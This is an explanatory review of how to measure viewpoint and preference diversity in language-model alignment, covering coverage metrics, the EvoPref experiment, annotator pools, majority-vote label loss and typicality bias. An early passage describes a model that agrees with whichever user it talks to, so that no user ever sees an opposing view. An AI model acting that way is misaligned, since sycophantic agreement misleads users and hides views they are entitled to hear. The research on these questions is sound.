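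A coverage score also depends on which responses it includes. Sorensen and colleagues allow a set of responses to satisfy the Overton aim, and suggest drawing several samples from a model to approximate the range of views. But a user normally sees only one of them. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, describe how much the pooled responses can differ from what each user sees when a model tends to agree with whoever it is talking to. Suppose 60 users say they favour car-free streets, 40 say the opposite, and the model agrees with all of them. The pooled responses cover both views in the same proportions as the users hold them, but no user has seen an opposing view. This would suit a developer who wants a steerable model, but a coverage score for Overton pluralism should use individual responses, or at least samples that all answer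 the same user.

### Coverage of what people write

Viewpoint coverage needs someone to define the clusters. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, avoid this by treating every human response as its own member of the set. A human response counts as covered if the embedding of at least one model response lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its own. LLM-Cov is the share of human responses that pass, and the In-Boundary Rate (IBR) is the share of model responses that lie within $\varepsilon$ of some human response:

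$$\text{LLM-Cov}=\frac{|\{h\in H: d(h,M)\le\varepsilon\}|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{IBR}=\frac{|\{m\in M: d(m,H)\le\varepsilon\}|}{|M|}$$

$H$ is the set of human responses, $M$ is the set of model responses, and $d$ is the distance to the nearest member of a set. Yang and colleagues illustrate the two measures with uses for a rope. Four people suggest lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing, and wearing the rope as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. Its first suggestion covers two human responses and its second covers one, so LLM-Cov is 3/4. None of the four people suggested a lash, so the IBR is 2/3. The IBR is roughly analogous to validity for viewpoints, though a suggestion outside the boundary may be either nonsense or just new.

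To set $\varepsilon$, Yang and colleagues measure the distance from each human response to its 15th nearest human neighbour and take the median. They also score a second human sample of the same size against the first. This gives a realistic ceiling, because even another group of people will miss some unusual responses. The tasks were to think of uses for a rope, name ten words as different from each other as possible, and write a short Harry Potter story. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which are small and dated by the standards of 2026.

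| | Uses for a rope | Ten different words | Harry Potter stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, second human sample | 0.889 | 0.894 | 0.885 |
| Coverage, models at temperature 0.3 | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.399 |
| Coverage, models at temperature 1.0 | 0.495 | 0.552 | 0.534 |
| IBR, second human sample | 0.900 | 0.930 | 0.899 |
| IBR, models at both temperatures | 0.944 | 0.977 | 0.966 |

Every model covered less than the second human sample on every task. The gap was largest for unusual responses, far from the centre of the human distribution. On average, the models also stayed inside the human boundary more often than people did, so a very high IBR may be a sign of conformity. Pooling responses from several models increased coverage by less with each model added, and the pool never matched the human sample's coverage, even though it contained more responses.

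These levels depend on the radius. The models' coverage of rope uses was 21% of the human sample's when Yang and colleagues set the radius at the 25th percentile of the neighbour distances, 40% at the median, and 60% at the 75th percentile. People covered more than the models at each radius, which makes that ordering more trustworthy than any single percentage. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in the story comparison, which is that the human texts are excerpts from a fan fiction site and their writers weren't answering the prompt that the models received.

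Because each human response counts once, LLM-Cov weights a view by the number of people who expressed it, but it doesn't measure how often the model expresses that view. In the earlier example, 100 people split 60/40 between A and B. If the embedding separates A from B perfectly, a policy that always writes A has a coverage of 0.60. A policy that writes B 2% of the time has an 87% chance of writing it at least once in 100 responses, so its expected coverage is $0.60+0.40\times0.87\approx0.95$. With ten responses, its expected coverage is 0.67. Yang and colleagues present the framework as a measure of distributional pluralism, but it can give a nearly perfect score to a policy that has cut a 40% view to 2% of its responses.

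The embedding is the other weak point. Two people and two language models judged 600 pairs of neighbouring responses. On the rope task, they found the human response and its nearest model response clearly similar in 77% of covered pairs and 23% of uncovered ones. On stories, only 32% of covered pairs clearly shared an event. Embeddings often place opposed opinions on the same topic close together, so a response arguing against something could count as covered by one arguing for it. A study of preferences would need to repeat this audit on pairs of responses that express opposed opinions.

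The method lists the texts that a model misses. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1,085 of 2,000 human story passages counted as covered. The covered passages more often mentioned characters and places from the original books, while the 915 missed passages more often included characters from elsewhere and used sentence fragments. A researcher can read the missed passages and decide whether their absence matters.

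### Coverage of trade-offs

People may also differ in how they weigh goals against each other, such as helpfulness against caution. Bonin and colleagues study this with simulated robots that take a weighting of objectives as an input, for example speed against energy use. An agent that serves every weighting well should behave differently for different weightings. Their effective coverage is again the order-1 effective number, with each outcome's share equal to the fraction of weightings for which it is the best outcome the agent offers. A weighting counts toward this number even if the best outcome offered is poor for it, so they add Abandoned Preference Mass (APM), the share of weightings for which the agent delivers less than 90% of the value that a baseline agent delivers.

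For example, a baseline agent might have three outcomes, whose values on two objectives are (10, 2), (7, 7) and (2, 10). If $w$ is the weight on the first objective, their weighted values are $2+8w$, $7$ and $10-8w$. The first outcome is best when $w$ is above 0.625, the third when $w$ is below 0.375, and the second in between, so their shares of the weight range are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375.

| Outcomes the agent offers | Effective coverage | APM |
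|---|---|---|
| Baseline: (10, 2), (7, 7), (2, 10) | 2.95 | 0% |
| The same three, each worth 20% less | 2.95 | 100% |
| Only (7, 7) | 1 | 56% |
| Only (9.5, 9.5) | 1 | 0% |

Effective coverage gives the first two agents the same score and the last one the lowest, although the last agent serves everybody at least 90% as well as the baseline does. It was also less informative than APM in the experiments. Bonin and colleagues tested a training shortcut that replaces the weighting the agent was asked to follow with the trade-off it achieved. Across 32 combinations of algorithm and task, the shortcut's effect on average value had a rank correlation of −0.73 with APM and only 0.40 with effective coverage. Bonin and colleagues note that some of the correlation with APM is automatic, because APM and average value are calculated from the same outcomes.

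For language models, the useful idea is to compare the value each kind of user gets before and after training. But the 90% rule won't work on the scores of a Bradley-Terry reward model, because their zero point is arbitrary. A fall from 5 to 4 leaves 80% of the value, so it counts as abandonment. If 10 is added to every score, the same fall is from 15 to 14, which leaves 93% and doesn't count. A researcher would need a quantity with a meaningful zero, such as the probability that a user prefers the model's response to a fixed alternative. APM also counts a preference as served if the baseline served it badly and the new model does no worse.

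### The EvoPref experiment

*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) makes the most direct claim that one training method covers more preferences than another. It argues that methods such as DPO, which improve one model step by step, settle into a narrow range of behavior, and that an evolutionary search over many models avoids this.

All the methods start from Mistral-7B-Instruct and train LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added to a model while its original weights stay fixed. The training data are about 170,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. EvoPref keeps a population of 32 adapters. In each of 50 generations, every adapter answers the same 256 prompts and receives three scores: helpfulness from a reward model, harmlessness from a safety classifier, and honesty from 100 TruthfulQA questions. The algorithm favours adapters that no other adapter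 beats on all three scores, and among those it favours the ones with few close neighbours. It creates new adapters by adding random noise and sometimes by blending two parents. An archive divides the range of each score into ten, giving 1,000 cells, and stores at most one adapter per cell. The final output is this archive, which holds 187 adapters on average.

Guo and colleagues define preference coverage as the share of 50 prompt clusters on which accuracy exceeds 60%. They ran each method 30 times with different seeds and gave every method 48 GPU-hours. The table gives the median over the runs. ORPO is similar to DPO but needs no reference model, and the next three methods are established evolutionary algorithms.

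| Method | What the search keeps | Median coverage |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 model | 67.1% |
| ORPO | 1 model | 70.0% |
| CMA-ES | 1 model | 72.5% |
| MOEA/D | A population | 76.9% |
| SMS-EMOA | A population of 32 | 78.2% |
| EvoPref | An archive of more than 100 | 82.5% |

The middle half of EvoPref's runs fell between 80.8% and 84.1%, and the middle half of ORPO's between 68.4% and 72.1%, so chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain the gap. Guo and colleagues report a relative improvement of 18%; the absolute difference is 12.5 percentage points, or about six of the 50 clusters. EvoPref also had a lower collapse rate, their measure of the share of prompts whose responses follow nearly the same template, and its RewardBench accuracy was about the same as ORPO's.

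### Testing the definition

Guo and colleagues do not report how they formed the prompt clusters or how many items each contains. They also don't define accuracy, but they compare it with random guessing, so it is probably the share of pairs in which a model ranks the response the annotator chose higher. The checks below are independent calculations from the figures in their paper.

Coverage across prompt clusters can show that a model handles many topics, but not that it serves many kinds of people, because the clusters group questions and the people who disagree about them may be spread across every cluster. Suppose that on every prompt the same 65% of people prefer one response and the same 35% prefer the other. A model that always sides with the majority agrees with 65% of the individual judgements in every cluster. It passes the 60% threshold in all 50 clusters, so its preference coverage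 is 100%, even though the minority loses on every prompt. If developers had first merged the judgements by majority vote, the model's accuracy would also be 100%.

The 60% bar is also easier to pass by guessing when clusters are small. Guo and colleagues say they chose it because it is statistically above chance, with $p<0.05$ for their cluster sizes. With $n$ items, the accuracy of a model that guesses has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The one-sided 5% level is 1.645 standard deviations above 50%, so for 60% to reach it, $n$ must be at least $(1.645\times0.5/0.1)^2\approx68$. Fifty clusters of that size need about 3,400 items. A guessing model passes about 13% of the time with 20 items per cluster and 17% with 10. Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison on 500 real user queries from WildChat, where EvoPref's coverage was 79.8% and ORPO's was 67.1%. If they used 50 clusters there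 too, each held only ten queries on average.

The decimals are odd as well. With 50 clusters, each run's score must be a multiple of 2%, so the median of 30 runs, which is the average of the two middle scores, must be a whole percentage. Yet only ORPO's median, 70.0%, is whole. Something must have been averaged before the median was taken, perhaps several evaluations of each run or several ways of forming the clusters, but the paper describes no such step. Averaging over the adapters in an archive can't fully explain the decimals, because DPO produces one model and its median is 67.1%. The missing step doesn't necessarily favour EvoPref, but nobody can reproduce the numbers without it.

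Guo and colleagues also offer a formula for the expected coverage of an archive, which they say predicts about 0.80 and so agrees with the experiment. The predicted share is

$$1-e^{-\mu T/(g^m c)}$$

with $\mu=32$ adapters, $T=50$ generations, $g^m=1{,}000$ cells and $c\approx4$ cells for each distinct mode of preference. These values give $1-e^{-0.4}\approx0.33$. To get 0.80, $c$ has to be 1. The formula as printed therefore doesn't support the measured coverage.

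One result suggests that much of the coverage existed before training. Random search, which tries adapters at random and keeps the best, had a median coverage of 68.8%, slightly above DPO's. The starting model had already learned to follow instructions and may cover two thirds of the clusters by itself. The tables don't report its coverage, so we can't tell whether DPO increased coverage, reduced it or left it unchanged.

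### One model against a collection

The most serious problem with the comparison is that EvoPref returns an archive of adapters, whereas DPO returns one model. Guo and colleagues do not explain how they compute a single coverage figure for the archive. They could average the coverage of the adapters, score one chosen adapter, or count a cluster as covered if any adapter meets the threshold, and these options differ greatly. A similar question arises in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, where the system drafts several candidate statements before choosing one. The paper averages the coverage of all the candidates, which measures the quality of the drafting separately from the choice.

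Counting the best adapter in each cluster would give a collection many chances to pass. If a model that guesses has a 5% chance of passing in a given cluster, at least one of 28 such independent models will pass $1-0.95^{28}=76\%$ of the time. Adapters trained from the same model make similar mistakes, so the real advantage would be smaller, but adding a model could never lower the score. EvoPref's results are consistent with this advantage but don't prove it. CMA-ES, the evolutionary method that returns one model, covered only 2.5 points more than ORPO, while the methods that keep many models gained more. Guo and colleagues report benchmark scores for the single best EvoPref adapter but not its coverage, which is the figure to compare with DPO's.

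*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis by the first author of the EvoPref paper, includes a fairer comparison, with an ensemble of 28 DPO models trained with different seeds, the same number as the adapters that EvoPref returns. The experiment uses a different starting model from the paper, Llama-3-8B, with 52,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and 200 generations. Its objectives are also different: a reward model's score, and an adapter's distance from its nearest neighbour in a three-dimensional space of response embeddings. Coverage is redefined as the share of occupied cells in a 75-cell grid of behaviours.

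| Method | Coverage of the 75-cell grid |
|---|---|
| One DPO model | 34.7% |
| 28 DPO models | 54.3% |
| MO-RLHF (RLHF with several objectives) | 63.8% |
| Group DPO | 68.4% |
| EvoPref, 28 adapters | 81.7% |

Training 28 DPO models instead of one adds 19.6 points, which is 42% of the 47.0-point gap between one DPO model and EvoPref. The thesis does not calculate this share. The remaining 27.4 points are better evidence for the evolutionary method, because both sides have 28 models. But DPO models that differ only in their seeds are a weak baseline, since training them on different subsets of annotators or with different values of $\beta$ would probably make them differ more. Guo also calls MO-RLHF the strongest method without evolution and puts EvoPref's lead at 17.9 points, but Group DPO scores higher in the same table, which reduces the lead to 13.3 points.

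The same question about averaging applies to the percentages. DPO's 34.7% is 26 of 75 cells, but none of the other figures gives a whole number of cells. For example, 81.7% would be 61.3 cells. EvoPref also selects its adapters partly for their distance from each other in behaviour space. If the grid divides up that space, EvoPref was trained for something very close to what Guo then measured, while DPO was not. Each cell stands for a kind of response, and people may not want every kind, so grid coverage is closer to a measure of spread than of preferences served.

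EvoPref's coverage hardly changes from the paper (82.5%) to the thesis (81.7%), while DPO's falls from 67.1% to 34.7%. DPO's deficit therefore grows from about 15 points to 47. The models, data and objectives changed along with the definition of coverage, so the definition can't explain the whole difference.

Measuring the coverage of a whole collection also assumes that each user gets the right model. Guo proposes choosing an adapter based on a user's profile, having a small classifier choose one based on the prompt, or blending several adapters. Each method can fail. For example, a classifier that sees only the prompt can't distinguish between two people who ask the same question but want different answers. The collection's coverage is therefore an upper limit on the coverage in actual use. Measuring what users get would require scoring each user's responses after the adapter is chosen.

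## Diversity in preference data

A preference can be missing from a dataset before developers train a model. Annotators may never see a response that expresses it, the developer may hire nobody who holds it, or the rule that turns judgements into labels may remove it. Each cause needs its own measurement, because fixing one leaves the others in place.

### The responses on offer

A researcher can apply the coverage measure from the previous section to the candidate responses themselves. For a group $g$, option coverage is the share of prompts on which at least one candidate suits the group:

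$$\text{Option coverage}_g=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{y\in Y_x}s_g(x,y)\ge t\Big]$$

$X$ is the set of prompts, $Y_x$ is the set of candidate responses to prompt $x$, $s_g(x,y)$ measures how well response $y$ suits group $g$, and $t$ is the cut-off for that score. If three in ten prompts have no candidate that suits a group, the group's option coverage is 70%. Hiring more members of the group does not change this figure.

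*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) examined how far model-written candidate responses restrict people's choices. The researchers first surveyed 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with public speaking, and picked one of four responses to each. One was the default response of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The same model wrote the other three when instructed to vary the values they expressed. The researchers then selected and labelled one response for each end of a value scale and one balanced response.

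For 70% of the prompts, the scale was one of two that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Each person's choices gave them a score between 0 and 1 on each scale. Scores varied widely within every country but differed little between the five countries.

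Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and a GPT-4o judge scored the answers. In English, almost all the models' scores fell towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends of the two scales. Only 41% of the human scores were at least as high as the lowest model score on both scales. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers, so collecting data only in English may narrow the options further.

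The 41% figure is less solid than it may seem, because Zhang and colleagues excluded every choice of the default response. Those choices made up 61% of the total in the United States and 35% in India. Each person saw about 14 prompts on the two scales, or seven per scale if the prompts split evenly, so an American's score on each scale rests on about three choices. With three choices, someone who picked at random among the three labelled responses would score exactly 0.5 only 26% of the time. Some of the spread between people is therefore due to chance, whereas each model's score is an average over all the prompts. The exclusion also removes the cases in which people were satisfied with what a model would normally write.

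The evidence on candidate sets avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on individual scores. Annotators usually compare at most four responses. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses independently from one model at temperature 1, at least one expressed traditional values on only 15% of prompts, and at least one expressed survival values on 30%, averaged across models. Raising the temperature did not reliably increase these shares.

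The proposed remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of response makes similar responses less likely. A simple way to do this is to ask a model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values, which raised the two shares to 60% and 53%. Reaching 60% with independent sampling would take 23 draws, too many for an annotator to compare. This estimate assumes that a model writes a traditional response with the same probability $p$ on every prompt. Four draws then include at least one such response with probability $1-(1-p)^4$, so a share of 15% implies that $p$ is about 4%.

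Zhang and colleagues also tested whether varied candidates help a model to learn different preferences. They took prompts from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models, and paired them with three kinds of candidate set. A GPT-4o judge chose the response in each set that best expressed a target value, and the researchers trained Llama models on those choices. The same judge then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model. A win rate of 0.5 means that training made no difference. These are the results for the model with 8 billion parameters, which the researchers trained on the chosen responses and then with DPO:

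| Target value | One model, independent draws | 21 models, independent draws | One model, varied on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Traditional | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Self-expression | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Survival | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Using 21 models instead of one made little difference, but giving a single model a short instruction made a large difference. This held for nearly all the other combinations of model and training method. The exception was the smaller model when the researchers put examples in its prompt instead of training it. Its win rate for survival values was 0.43 with the varied candidates and 0.49 with candidates from the 21 models.

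The experiment shows that narrow candidate sets limit what a model can learn. The judge applied a written definition of each value, so the experiment did not test whether real groups would recognise their views in the results. A model instructed to write diverse responses may also produce caricatures. In a pilot study with about 200 people per country, Zhang and colleagues invited participants to describe a better response if none of the options fitted. Counting how often annotators do this would measure option coverage directly.

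### Who the annotators are

Zhang and colleagues used varied candidates to collect Community Alignment, a public preference dataset. They compare it with HH-RLHF and with PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024:

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Keeps each annotator's choices separate | No | Yes | Yes |
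| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

A simple count of annotators can overstate their variety. In HH-RLHF, 28 of the 115 annotators supplied most of the judgements. The effective number, introduced earlier for types of response, can also be calculated for annotators. If those 28 people supplied 80% of the judgements in equal shares and the other 87 split the rest equally, the order-2 effective number would be 43.

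A smaller pool of annotators is also more likely to miss a view altogether. If a share $s$ of users hold a view, the probability that none of $n$ randomly chosen annotators holds it is $(1-s)^n$. For a view that 5% of users hold, this is 24% with 28 annotators and 0.3% with 115. But real recruitment isn't random. Annotators for Community Alignment needed some proficiency in English, so the dataset excludes people who speak no English, even though it includes subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

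Keeping each annotator's identity, at least as an anonymous code, lets a researcher reweight the data towards a target population or check whether the same people are repeatedly outvoted. PRISM allows this, but each prompt has only one annotator, so two people's choices may differ because their prompts differed. DICES, which Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, contains separate ratings from several people for each conversation, so a researcher can compare people's ratings of the same text, though only on safety.

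Recruiting by demographic group helps only if people's preferences differ between groups. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026) tested whether they do by having 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. On emotional awareness, conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating, and Black participants 44% higher odds than White participants. These percentages are differences in odds, although the paper describes them as differences in the ratings themselves.

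They then used DPO to train seven open models on ratings from one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was 0.046. These effects are statistically significant but small.

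Members of the same group also disagreed. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues likewise found more variation within countries than between them. A developer who fills quotas for gender, ethnicity and country could therefore still miss many preferences.

### More items or more judges per item

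A fixed budget buys either many items with few judges each or fewer items with more judges. Suppose a developer can pay for 30,000 judgements, and 60% of people would prefer response A on a given item:

| Judges per item | Items | Standard error of the measured split on one item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 49 points |
| 2 | 15,000 | 35 points |
| 10 | 3,000 | 15 points |
| 100 | 300 | 5 points |

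One judge per item gives the most precise estimate of people's average preference across prompts, but it can't show whether people disagree about any one prompt. Two judges per item are enough to estimate average disagreement. On a 60/40 item, they differ with probability $2\times0.6\times0.4=48\%$, and averaging over thousands of items makes the estimate precise. Estimating the split on one item takes many more judges. Even with ten, 37% of 60/40 items would show a tie or a majority for the less popular response.

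Community Alignment used a mixed design. Many annotators judged the same fixed prompts and also wrote their own, which widened the range of topics. A typical annotator made 67 comparisons, so a researcher can look for a consistent pattern in one person's choices, something that isn't possible with pooled votes.

### What labels delete

Suppose 60 residents want more car-free streets, 40 want none, and all 100 would accept a trial period. If each must choose one response, the response in favour gets 60 votes, the response against gets 40, and the trial gets none, even though it is the only response everybody accepts. Asking residents which responses they accept would show this, but not which one each likes most, so a dataset that records both keeps more information about their preferences.

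Majority voting deletes more. If a dataset contains many items on which 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, the share of labels that favour B depends on how many people judge each item:

| Judges per item | Labels that favour B after a majority vote |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 11 | 25% |
| 25 | 15% |

Hiring more judges therefore makes the labels less diverse if the developer takes a majority vote. This loss can be measured by minority retention, which is the minority's share of the labels divided by its share of the judgements. Minority retention is 38% with 25 judges per item, and would be 100% if the developer kept the individual judgements as labels.

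Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, study a related loss, which they call Preference-Validity Compression. Let $u_i(x,y)$ be 1 if person $i$ finds response $y$ acceptable for prompt $x$, and 0 otherwise. The acceptance rate among $n$ people, and the response that a single-winner rule keeps, are

$$A(x,y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i(x,y), \qquad y^*\in\arg\max_{y}A(x,y).$$

Chua and colleagues define $V(x)$ as the set of responses that are acceptable under some legitimate cultural, historical, linguistic, regional or moral viewpoint. Compression happens when a single winning response $y^*$ replaces $V(x)$. They prove that a single winner can't preserve a set with more than one member, but this follows from the definitions. The open question is how often $V(x)$ has more than one member. Nobody can observe $V(x)$ directly, so Chua and colleagues count the responses that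 most participants accept.

The study took place in Malaysia, where ethnic, religious and regional differences shape many public debates. Twenty participants judged three model-written responses to each of 107 prompts, with three participants per prompt. They could accept any number of responses and wrote a short reason for each rating. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three participants accepted more than one response. Under a single-winner rule, which keeps one response per prompt and discards the rest, the third response in each set won on only 14 prompts, although it had majority support on 73. The rule discarded 80% of that response's acceptances.

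Chua and colleagues don't compare the 79% figure with chance. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, each response would have won a majority with probability 0.72, and about 80% of prompts would have had at least two responses with majority support. The observed 79% is almost exactly what random acceptance would produce. Under the stricter requirement that all three participants accept a response, 23 prompts had two or more accepted responses, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

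The difference in how often each response won is also uncertain. On 44 prompts, two or more responses tied for first place, so the winner depended on the tie-breaking rule. The first response won on 57 prompts and the second on 36, although participants accepted the second slightly more often overall. A rule that favours the first response in a tie could produce this pattern.

Participants still accepted more than one response in 70% of their judgements, so a forced choice would have discarded responses they found acceptable. The evidence that the discarded responses express coherent alternative views comes from the participants' written reasons, not from these counts. The paper illustrates those reasons with four prompts. For one prompt, about whether a private company should use Malay, all three participants accepted practical business advice, and two also accepted a response about the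 tension between national identity and office norms.

### Testing ways to handle disagreement

Ali and colleagues tested what happens when developers train on the same ratings after combining them in different ways. Their participants rated 1,761 responses, with an average of 3.1 people per response. The researchers trained seven models on toxicity ratings with DPO and had GPT-4o-mini score the new answers from 0 to 1. The number of ratings or labels in each version follows from their description:

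| Treatment of disagreement | Ratings or labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each response | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. The table only partly supports Ali and colleagues' conclusion that disagreement carries useful information. Averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it removes the disagreement about each response. Keeping one person's rating of each response preserves the mix of opinions across the dataset, but it worked no better than a majority vote. The amount of data, and whether the labels reflect how strongly people felt, could explain much of the pattern. For example, requiring unanimity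 did worst, but it also left the fewest examples.

They also compared rating scales. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for two-point ratings. All three versions came from the same five-point ratings, and the two-point version left out neutral answers, so it again contained less data. A fairer test would have a separate group of people use each scale.

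Toxicity is also an indirect measure of whether diverse preferences are preserved. A model can become less toxic even if its outputs don't reflect the views of people who disagreed with the majority about what counts as toxic. To find out whether a labelling rule preserves minority preferences, a researcher would have to ask the people in the minority to judge the trained models.

### Typicality bias

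Annotators may also favour text because it sounds familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), by a different Zhang and colleagues, calls this tendency typicality bias. Estimating it requires a measure of familiarity and a way to hold quality constant. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) summarises the *Verbalized Sampling* finding that annotators tend to prefer the response to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when both are equally correct.

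A small bias in the data can have a large effect after training. Suppose the score that a reward model learns contains an extra term for familiarity:

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ reflects what people value apart from familiarity, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Substituting this score into the formula for the optimal policy gives

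$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

If people value two responses equally and the reference model writes one 60% of the time and the other 40%, the trained policy keeps that split when annotators have no bias toward familiar text. With an illustrative $\alpha=0.5$, annotators would pick the more familiar response 55% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, the trained policy's odds of writing that response rise from 1.5 to $1.5^6\approx11.4$, so it writes it 92% of the time.

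Matching responses on correctness does not prove that familiarity causes the preference. A base model may also give higher probability to clearer or better organised text, which annotators have good reasons to prefer. A stronger test would compare responses in common and unusual wording that have the same content and equal clarity ratings.

The Community Alignment survey offers indirect evidence of typicality bias. Participants chose the default response 35% to 61% of the time, depending on the country, when picking at random would give 25%. But the other responses came from an instruction to express particular values, which may have made them less natural answers to the question.

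Collecting more comparisons would not remove the bias, because each new annotator may share it. Training on people's own answers instead can bring a model's rate of repetition close to theirs. Skobelev and colleagues trained four small models to imitate answers to three social surveys. They measured how often two answers from a model coincided, relative to how often two people's answers did. Before training, the typical ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9 for three of the models, so their answers coincided more often than people's. With enough data, the ratio came close to 1 for all four, though a matching rate of repetition doesn't guarantee that a model gives the same answers as people. Answers that people write themselves are also not limited to a set of candidates.

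### Error, ambiguity or different values

Much disagreement may come from annotators misreading questions or clicking carelessly, rather than from differences in values. A dataset that preserves these mistakes is no more representative than one that removes them. Raw disagreement rates don't show how much disagreement comes from mistakes. Ali and colleagues found disagreement on 85.3% of responses, but they counted any difference on a five-point scale, including one between "agree" and "strongly agree".

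Asking the same person to judge the same item again can separate unstable choices from stable ones. Let $d_{\text{same}}$ be how often people contradict their own earlier choice, and $d_{\text{different}}$ how often two different people disagree. If a person's repeated choices are independent of each other, apart from that person's underlying leaning, the share of disagreement that reflects stable differences between people is

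$$S=1-\frac{d_{\text{same}}}{d_{\text{different}}}.$$

The same 60/40 vote can reflect different amounts of stable disagreement. On such an item, two randomly chosen people disagree 48% of the time. If people contradict themselves 12% of the time when asked again, three quarters of that disagreement is stable. If everyone instead chooses A with a probability of 60%, people contradict themselves 48% of the time, so none of the disagreement is stable and $S$ is zero.

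Annotators who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are, so they should make the second judgement some time later, with the responses in a different order. A stable difference between annotators can still be an error, for example if one annotator always misunderstands a technical term or always picks the longer response. An annotator who likes two responses equally may also pick a different one each time without making an error.

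Written reasons help with these cases. Chua and colleagues give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. Some people would say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and others 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Their reasons would show that they are answering different questions, and a response that explains both dates could satisfy everyone. Other disagreements would remain after any clarification. In a 2024 survey of young Malaysians that Chua and colleagues cite, 49% supported continued privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% supported equal treatment regardless of race or religion.

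Community Alignment includes written reasons for 44% of its comparisons, which makes this kind of check possible on a large scale. But people can't always explain their choices accurately, and a short comment such as "more practical" might describe a value or the quality of the writing. Annotators also had to write their reasons in English, even when the conversation was in another language.

Separate ratings for different qualities can further narrow down why people disagree. In the study by Ali and colleagues, participants who rated a response as emotionally aware also rated it as toxic 20.8% of the time. Two people might see the same strengths and faults in a response and still disagree about whether it is good overall. If their ratings of each quality match but their overall choices differ, they probably weigh the qualities differently. If their toxicity ratings also differ, they may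 have different standards of offence, or one of them may have missed a sentence in the response.

Removing careless annotators reduces error, but a developer who identifies them by how often they disagree with the majority will delete minority preferences along with the mistakes. Ali and colleagues excluded about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving the same rating to every quality. Attention checks and time limits don't depend on a person's opinions.

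## What a reward model keeps of people's disagreement

A dataset may contain every individual judgement, but fitting a reward model reduces them to one score per response. A 60/40 vote for A over B gives a score gap of 0.405 whether 60 people always pick A and 40 always pick B, or all 100 pick A 60% of the time. There is a minority that a model could fail to serve only in the first case.

### Telling noise from opposing camps

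Let $p_i$ be the probability that person $i$ picks A. If each person judges the pair once, the probability that a randomly chosen person picks A is the average of the $p_i$, which is 0.6 in both cases. The two cases therefore produce the same data, however many people are asked. Asking each person twice would distinguish them, because members of opposing camps repeat their choices, whereas people who each pick A 60% of the time often change theirs.

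A developer can also compare one person's choices on different prompts. Suppose the same people judge two responses about cycle lanes, and 60% prefer the one in favour. If everyone has the same 60% chance of picking the response in favour on each topic, and each choice is independent, 36% (60% of 60%) will pick it on both. If the same 60% support both policies, 60% will. An anonymous code for each annotator and several judgements per person are enough for this test.

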